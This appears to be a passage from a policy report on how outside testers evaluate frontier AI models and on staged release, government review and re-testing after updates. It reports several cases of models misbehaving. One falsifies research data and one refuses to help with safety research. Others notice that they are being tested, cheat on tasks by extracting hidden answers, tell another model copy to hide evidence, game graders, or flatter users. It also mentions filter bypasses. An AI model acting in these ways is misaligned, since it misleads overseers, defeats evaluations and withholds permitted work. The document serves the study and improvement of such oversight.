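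The UK AISI did reach conclusions after three working days with an early snapshot, probably because it could reuse tests it had already run on older models. It looked mainly for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. It also mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% of interactions, compared with 11%), even though it was better at telling which of two conversations was a test (right 80% of the time, compared with 72%). Anthropic reports that AISI later confirmed the findings appeared to hold for the final model.

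Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra seven months later. In one scenario, Astra worked on simulated research into AI welfare and falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about alignment, partly because Apollo had so little time.

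Apollo completed tens of thousands of runs, even though it could see the model's reasoning for only two of the three days. More chips would not have helped much, because building situations that a model will mistake for real work, and checking that it does, takes weeks.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even the final snapshot can be hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

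| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment mainly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI. To get a usable number, METR would probably have to close the loopholes in its tasks and run them again, which it can't do in a few days.

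### Scores that belong to another version

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used far more computing. In April 2025 it released a different version of o3, which scored 53% at the medium setting in tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI. The released model also used less computing per puzzle, so the effect of the extra months of training can't be judged from the drop. But customers who expected the December result from the April model would not have got it.

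Meta's case was more misleading. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this version in its announcement, but people could download only a different one, which later entered the ranking at number 32.

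Safety results can be attributed to the wrong version in the same way, even when the developer hides nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updates that August, distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT got the August version, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. METR had published its test results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A ChatGPT user who looks them up will find a test of a model that ChatGPT no longer uses, at least for ordinary chats.

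Google gave outside testers access to the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off, but did not release the stable version until 17 June. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all ran the last round of their own safety tests on the version they released. So outside tests often cover an older version than the developers' own final tests do.

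Developers could avoid most of the confusion with little effort by computing a hash when they freeze a snapshot and giving it to every tester, so that each report can include it. Matching hashes would show that the testers had the released version, but if the hashes differed, readers could not tell from them how much the two versions differ in behaviour. SecureBio already discloses which configurations of a model it had and for how long, and it says in its public reports if it thinks its access was inadequate.

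### A six-week cycle with a four-week test

Suppose a company releases a new version every six weeks and gives outside testers the full four weeks. Day 0 is the previous release and day 42 the next. The company needs a week after the test to read the results, fix what it can and decide whether to go ahead. Then

freeze day = 42 − 28 − 7 = 7

The outside testers have to get their snapshot only a week after the previous release. If the company trains the new version from day 0 to day 35 and keeps the last week for its own final tests, four of the five weeks of training happen after that snapshot.

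| Length of outside test | Testers' snapshot frozen on | Later training untested | Share of the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | day 32 | 3 days | 9% |
| 1 week | day 28 | 7 days | 20% |
| 2 weeks | day 21 | 14 days | 40% |
| 4 weeks | day 7 | 28 days | 80% |

The number of days between an early snapshot and the release is a crude measure of how much the model changed. A week of training to fix odd characters matters less than a day of RL on hacking tasks. The training an early snapshot lacks can make it look either better or worse than the release. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview would have looked more reckless than the final version. Testing an early snapshot of o3 would have understated the released model's tendency to please the grader.

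In the table, a longer test looks self-defeating only because the company keeps changing the version it plans to release. It could instead freeze a snapshot on day 7, release it unchanged on day 42, and meanwhile train the next version from a copy. It would then freeze the next snapshot on day 49 and release it on day 84. Customers would still get a new version every six weeks, each with six weeks more training than the last, and outside testers would have four weeks to test each one.

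On this schedule, each model is five weeks old at launch instead of one. The company falls four weeks behind when it adopts the schedule, and the delay doesn't grow after that. This is a real disadvantage when rivals release new models within weeks of each other, but a much smaller one than releasing models less often, which is how people sometimes describe the choice.

Testers would need more staff as well. A team that spends four weeks of every six on one developer's models is busy two thirds of the time, so testing three developers' models on this schedule would take two full teams for each kind of test.

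### Why developers give so little time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses several reasons for restricting access. Long tests can delay a launch, and employees have to spend time supervising the testers and answering their questions. The model may also change so much during 20 business days of testing that the results no longer apply to the released version.

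The security reasons depend on what testers can do with the model. Someone with the helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack. If testers examine the safety filters closely and their notes leak, the filters could become easier to bypass. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens can help an outsider work out its size and architecture. Testers who work for several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

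Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk. Testers can work through an interface that doesn't expose the model's parameters, using accounts that expire automatically, while the developer logs what they do. For the most sensitive work, they can come to the developer's offices. Other industries already give auditors access under similar rules.

Testers need secrecy too, because a developer that stored their questions could train on them and spoil the test. The EU code therefore tells developers not to keep or analyse testers' inputs and outputs without permission. SecureBio also keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares scores on it with scores on its other tasks.

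The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm and supplement the company's own tests where appropriate. Treating outside tests as only a supplement may make a few days seem enough, but so short a test is harder to accept when the internal evidence is weak, which is when an independent result would be most useful.

The launch date probably explains most of the shortage of testing time. Security is a good reason to limit what testers can open, but it does not explain the short periods well, because a tester who can query the model for three days could leak most of the same things as one who has four weeks. Developers also sometimes had a usable model earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. Anthropic used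 Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, which would have been long enough for a 20-day test, though not on the final snapshot.

### Getting more from the same weeks

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Level | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | send requests and read answers, sometimes with the written reasoning, a helpful-only version or the filters off |
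| Grey-box | also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model on their own data |
| White-box | also read and change all internal activity, use gradients, and set their own training objective |

Access to token probabilities can save testers time. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 1,000 attempts. By the 3/p rule from the previous section, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If they can read the probability of "yes" directly, they need only one. This shortcut works poorly for agents, whose misbehaviour may unfold over hundreds of steps. Deeper access also usually means more work, because testers need time to fine-tune a model or study its internals.

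To get an outside test of the version that people will use, a company can combine several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier access | problems that take weeks to investigate | changes in later training | outsiders learn about the model sooner |
| Short repeat test on the final snapshot | changes in behaviour that testers already know how to measure | new kinds of behaviour | the company must keep a few days free |
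| Standing access to all major snapshots | gradual changes, and faults in the tests themselves | incidents and logs inside the company | permanent staff and security on both sides |
| Evaluators inside the company | incidents, monitoring failures, problems in training | what their hosts keep from them | independence |

Earlier access and a short repeat test fit together well. Testers spend four weeks on an early snapshot, develop the experiments they need, and run the best of them again on the release candidate. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of 10,000 runs at first, and the testers repeat all 10,000 at the end. The standard error of the difference is about

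√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

A change of more than 0.4 points is then unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 runs each time, the change would have to exceed 1.2 points. Apollo's work on Astra shows that testers can complete the larger number of runs within days once the scenarios exist.

Repeating old tests won't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to test for, so testers should keep part of the last few days for open-ended attacks on the final version, with its filters on and off. If the scores have changed, the company must separately judge how far the earlier results still apply, as it must with every later update.

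With standing access, testers would not have to negotiate access for each launch. They could use early snapshots to fix problems in their software and see when a behaviour first appeared, as the researchers did with o3. The arrangement should also cover older versions for some time after the company replaces them because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, others need stable access to the same model to replicate a result. However, a permanent connection to unreleased models makes an outside organisation an attractive target for thieves, and smaller testers may not be able to afford the necessary security.

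To answer some questions, outside testers need access to the company as well as the model. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a later model shows far less of this, METR would want to know whether the model has improved or has learned to avoid the monitoring. METR thinks testers can't settle this in a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to internal systems.

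Evaluators who worked inside the company could read monitoring logs, see which incidents staff had left out of a report, and check that the tested snapshot was the one on the serving machines. Draft EU rules would give official evaluators similar access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the draft covers access to a model's parameters and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as every level of access that the company's own employees have.

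A company that sets the terms of access can also limit what outside testers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns that the public should not regard such an evaluation as formal oversight. Evaluators working inside the company would see more confidential information, which would give the company more grounds to object. Their contract would need a rule like SecureBio's, which lets a developer have confidential details removed but not unfavourable findings.

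## Widening access in steps

A public launch exposes a model to far more people and tasks than any test. A company can limit the harm from faults that testers missed by widening access gradually, and it can stop or go back if something goes wrong. It has several settings to work with:

| What the company widens | Narrow setting | Wide setting | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | a few dozen partner organisations | anyone with an account | yes |
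| Functions | chat only | agents with tools, fine-tuning | yes |
| Usage limits | a few requests a day | long jobs with many agents | yes |
| Looseness of safeguards | filters block most hacking and biology requests | vetted users work without those filters | yes, except for answers already given |
| Access to the parameters | on the company's servers only | anyone can download them | no |

Once people have copies of the parameters, the company can't monitor how they use them, add a filter or withdraw the model. A plan that leaves releasing the parameters until last also depends on keeping the file secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to publish the parameters later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

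### GPT-2, released by size

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, one at a time. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Anyone could download them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

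Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation. They sorted possible attackers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Four outside research institutions studied the model under separate agreements. By November, OpenAI had these findings:

- People gave text from the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version.
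- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text. In August, OpenAI had put the accuracy that a working system would probably need at 99.9% or more.
- Some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had done it. It acknowledged that it could not see what states and skilled criminals were doing.

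Other groups replicated GPT-2 during the nine months, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience with language models, then trained and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cloud computing cost at about $50,000.

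Critics had objected from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some suspected a bid for publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let journalists but not researchers try the full model, and had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang argued that people's best protection against fake text is knowing how easy it is to make, as with edited photographs. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible if OpenAI committed to a release date.

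The lack of visible misuse doesn't show who was right. Staged release may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful for it. The design also limited what OpenAI could learn, because each step released a different model. Months of harmless use of the 355-million-parameter version were only indirect evidence about a version more than four times as large. Companies now usually give more people access to the same snapshot in steps, so what they see at one step applies more directly to the next.

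### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. In May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was keeping the model from the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

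On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both have the same parameters. When classifiers in Fable 5 detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict and planned to loosen them later, so that it could release the rest of the model's abilities sooner.

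Anthropic can loosen the filters separately for each field. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. For biology, Anthropic planned a trusted-access programme that would give a small number of researchers the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters still on. An approved biologist, or someone who stole their password, would then get only some of Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic also requires all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' data, to be stored for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

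Fable 5's usage limits widened in steps too, but mainly because Anthropic was short of chips. Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for it separately. On 18 July, Willison reported in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that Anthropic would instead keep it in the more expensive plans, at 50% of their limits. He attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Usage limits also restrict how much an attacker can do with one account, but a company that sets them according to capacity may raise them before it has new evidence about safety.

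### The orders of 2 and 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set out a voluntary procedure for new frontier models:

- The government tests a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
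- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The executive order's 30-day period comes before the partner preview, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days. The order rules out using any part of this framework to create a mandatory licence. An earlier version had a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). Officials had 60 days to work out the details, so the procedure did not yet exist when the government intervened in two launches that same month.

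The government first intervened on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched. It used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

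Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic has a great deal at stake in this account, but others could check the comparison.

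Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. It objects that narrow ways around the filters exist for every model, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would stop nearly all launches. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since begun drafting a scale that rates a bypass by

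- how much it adds to what other available tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first point, based on Anthropic's evidence. An agreed scale might not have prevented the order, but it would have given both sides something specific to argue about on the first day.

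### GPT-5.6 and its twenty partners

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of companies instead of the wider launch it had wanted. NDTV Profit, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, described the approval as "customer by customer".

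Officials wanted early access to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before many people had the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

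The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI widened the preview on 7 July and opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given its approval, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted". That reply is legally consistent with the executive order, but OpenAI was deciding whether to agree two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's best model off the market, so it can hardly have felt free to refuse.

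| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | about 150 more, once each met the security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | the public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | no customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | some US organisations |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | about 20 partners |
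| 1 July | Fable 5 | the public |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | the public |

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The best argument for a limited release is that it gives defenders time, and Glasswing is the only case with figures. By 22 May, after about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in that range. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

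Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Far fewer of these flaws reached the stage of a repair:

| Stage, by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | about 530 |
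| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The company pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90 days before a flaw is made public, and said it expected many more patches soon.

Three months later, there had been fairly little progress. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, still under 2% of the findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but his count comes from Anthropic's own records.

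Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is misleading, since fixing a flaw takes longer than withdrawing a report. The 247 make up 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure were right, although maintainers had yet to deal with most of the rest. His point about severity is stronger. Of the findings that Claude and the maintainers had both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical.

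In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. His objection to the secrecy is fair, though publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. His claim about Mythos's ability is hard to reconcile with results from outside Anthropic. The UK AISI, for example, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

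The early access clearly helped organisations that, like Mozilla, own their code and have staff to repair it. For open-source software, it mostly produced a long list of flaws. Nobody has measured how many attacks early access prevented, so a company can't say how much the delay was worth.

### What a quiet preview can rule out

Suppose that partners use a model for 100,000 sessions without a serious incident. By the 3/n rule from the section on internal use, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the public then uses the model for 100 million sessions, up to about 3,000 serious incidents remain compatible with the preview. In general,

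incidents still compatible = 3 × (sessions in the next step ÷ sessions so far)

If a company has seen no incidents so far and increases use tenfold at each step, it can expect at most about 30 incidents in the next step, at 95% confidence.

Widening access slowly limits the number of incidents that occur before a company notices a problem and stops it. If the true rate is 1 incident in 33,000 sessions and an effective response comes a week after the first incident, a service with 100,000 sessions a day would have about 21 incidents in that week, and one with 10 million a day would have about 2,100. If the company could respond within an hour, the larger service would have about 13. Better monitoring can therefore allow a company to widen access somewhat faster.

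The rule assumes that later sessions resemble earlier ones, which isn't true for misuse. A company chooses preview partners because it trusts them, so hardly any will try to build a weapon or break into a bank. A preview with twenty such partners can reveal accidents, bugs and filters that block too much, but it provides almost no evidence about what criminals will do after the launch.

Hired attackers have to supply that evidence. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, and outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. The same arithmetic applies to hours as to sessions, so attackers of similar skill could still find up to three in every 1,000 hours. If people spent 10,000 hours attacking the model in its first week, 30 successes would be consistent with the test result. The UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak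 in a brief test, which suggests that a skilled team could find one in a limited amount of time, and Anthropic expected someone to do so eventually. The company should therefore also test, before launch, how quickly it can detect and block a working jailbreak.

### Conditions for the next step

A preview is useful as a test only if the company has decided beforehand what result would delay the next step. Reasonable conditions differ from one step to the next:

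| Step | What to test during it | Result that permits the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Government and outside testers | dangerous abilities without safeguards; attacks on the filters | no broad bypass in an agreed number of expert hours |
| Selected partners | real work, with staff reviewing every serious alert | no serious incident in an agreed number of sessions; few harmless requests blocked |
| Public, with strict filters and low limits | misuse by strangers; time from first alert to response | staff stop simulated and real attacks within the agreed time |
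| Public, with higher limits and narrower filters | each filter separately, before and after the change | fewer harmless requests blocked, with no rise in harmful answers |
| Vetted users, with some filters off | identity checks, stolen accounts, use outside the agreed purpose | the company can account for unusual activity |
| Downloadable parameters | the helpful-only version, with further fine-tuning by attackers | it adds little to what anyone can already obtain |

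Vetted users can get access before or after the public, as they did with Mythos, because their access depends on who they are and how well the company can monitor them. A successful release with filters on doesn't justify publishing the parameters, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Before publishing them, the company has to be willing to let anyone use the helpful-only version.

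OpenAI used its preview of GPT-5.6 partly to test whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work with the filters in place. Filters can interrupt many harmless sessions even when they intervene rarely. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At a rate of 5%, even if one session in 1,000 were malicious and the filters caught every one, 49 out of 50 interrupted sessions would be harmless.

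If a model is good at hacking, the company should also wait to launch it until maintainers have fixed a set share of the serious flaws in widely used software and users have installed the fixes. The number of flaws its partners have found is a poor measure of whether the public is safer. The company should also set a latest launch date, so that one slow project can't delay the launch forever.

The company also needs a rule for when to restrict access again. The events of June show that a provider can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doing so is disruptive. Lower limits or a stricter filter will often be enough for a narrow fault. The company can suspend access if a bypass works for many kinds of attack and people are already using it.

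### Whether the steps are worth the delay

Most new versions are only a little better than the one before. If everyone can already use a model with nearly the same dangerous abilities, withholding the new one for a month protects almost nobody. This is a good reason not to stage every release. OpenAI could hardly stage every release anyway, because it puts out a new main version about every seven weeks. A full 30-day government review followed by a 13-day preview would take 43 of those 49 days.

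But small improvements compound. If ten releases in a row each improve a dangerous ability by 10%, the last model is about 2.6 times as good at it as the model before the series. A company that compares each version only with its predecessor would stage none of these releases, so it should compare each version with the last one that had a staged release.

Rivals may also catch up before defenders have finished. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol 24 days later and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. A single rival doesn't disprove Anthropic's forecast, which was about many companies. But OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 93 days after Glasswing began. That is barely longer than the normal 90-day disclosure period, and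 a maintainer who received a report in May had much less time before the release.

This makes the timing of a preview more important, but the preview can still be useful. GPT-5.6 had its own filters, so attackers did not get everything that Mythos's partners had. Even a short head start can help if defenders use it to make repairs, and maintainers could get extra staff or money before the reports arrive. With GPT-2, the head start mattered less over time because OpenAI had described the method and students could repeat it for $50,000.

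Withholding a model also hurts people who would have used it well. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing included about 200 organisations after its expansion, at most roughly one in a thousand of those. By comparison, the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 did little harm to the users who had to wait. A delay that short is easy to justify for a model with new hacking abilities if somebody uses the time to test it.

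### Choosing the first users

Whoever picks the early users gives them an advantage over their competitors. A developer may favour big customers and organisations that praise its products. A government may favour companies that have good relations with it, and it can punish the others without having to explain why.

The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with AI security tools. In practice, large companies have had an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have read the framework for reviewing models, while the government largely left out open-source developers. Officials finished the framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

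Keeping the hacking tests secret is justified because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but the rest doesn't need to be secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review such models before release, but wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. She points out that under encryption export rules, companies have long been able to look up the permitted key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

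In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them early access next time. A board would need security clearance and have to decide within days, which may be why nobody has set one up for frontier models.

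Until someone does, developers and governments could publish the criteria for choosing partners, name the partners once the preview is over, and reserve some places for applicants with no ties to either. Anthropic's criterion for Glasswing, how many people an attack on the organisation's software would affect, is a sensible start. But Anthropic should also consider whether the organisation can fix the flaws it learns about, and offer help to those that can't. Otherwise the volunteers who maintain widely used code will get more reports than they can handle, while companies with large security teams get most of the benefit.

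## Deciding when a changed model must be tested again or withdrawn

Developers rarely repeat every test when they update a model, because some tests take weeks, many updates are small, and the next update is often due within a month or two. Instead, they usually argue that the earlier results still apply.

### Carrying old results over to a new version

OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous abilities on a near-final snapshot of o1, one of its first reasoning models, and outside experts attacked the same snapshot. OpenAI then trained the model further to follow formats and instructions better. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) concluded that the earlier results still applied because the pre-trained model was the same and the later post-training was incremental. It ran other tests, including those for refusals and jailbreaks, on the snapshot it released on 5 December 2024.

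The argument depends on four claims:

- both snapshots come from the same pre-trained model
- the training between them was small
- that training did not affect anything the old tests measured
- if it did, the tests that the company repeated would show it

A shared pre-trained model is weak evidence that two versions will behave similarly. The o3 snapshots described earlier all came from one RL run, yet the late one was far more likely to break a promise in order to satisfy its grader. The purpose of the extra training doesn't reliably predict its effects either. A model trained to follow instructions better may also become better at carrying out a long hacking plan.

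The repeated tests therefore matter most, and they have to be sensitive enough to show a change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* acknowledges that the company's recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test of forbidden requests, so the test no longer gives a useful signal of small changes.

OpenAI used the same argument more sparingly for o3-mini. According to the *o3-mini system card*, it carried over only the conclusions from red-teaming and from two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran every other test on the final model. This is a better use of the argument, because tests with people take longer to repeat than automated ones.

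Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the tests in the o1 card were largely not run on o1. He overstates this for the refusal tests, but one of the card's results supports him. OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive, but those responses came from o1-preview, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

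On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. (Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear.)

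The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

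| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests | generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported flattery |
| Test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test than to the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also not a fully independent check, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would have done well on the test.

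The carry-over argument would have failed here in the same way. OpenAI regarded the update as small, but several small changes together had an effect that none had shown alone, and no test measured it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions it puts before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model, or a partly corrected one, for up to five days. Copying a model's parameters to thousands of chips can take seconds, as Moonshot's figures show, but OpenAI also had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. A company that may need to restore an earlier version quickly should practise doing so before a launch.

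Afterwards, OpenAI said it would

- treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well
- add tests for flattery to its launch process
- give more weight to people who try the model by hand
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations

Until then, OpenAI had used tests of deception and made-up facts more to track overall progress than to block launches. OpenAI includes "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" in its list of lessons.

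In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Critics replied that the model's usual answer had changed, from "prime" to "composite", more than its ability had. That distinction hardly mattered to a customer whose software depended on the answers. Moving aliases make such changes a bigger problem, because a customer can receive a new version without doing anything.

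### Changes that leave the parameters alone

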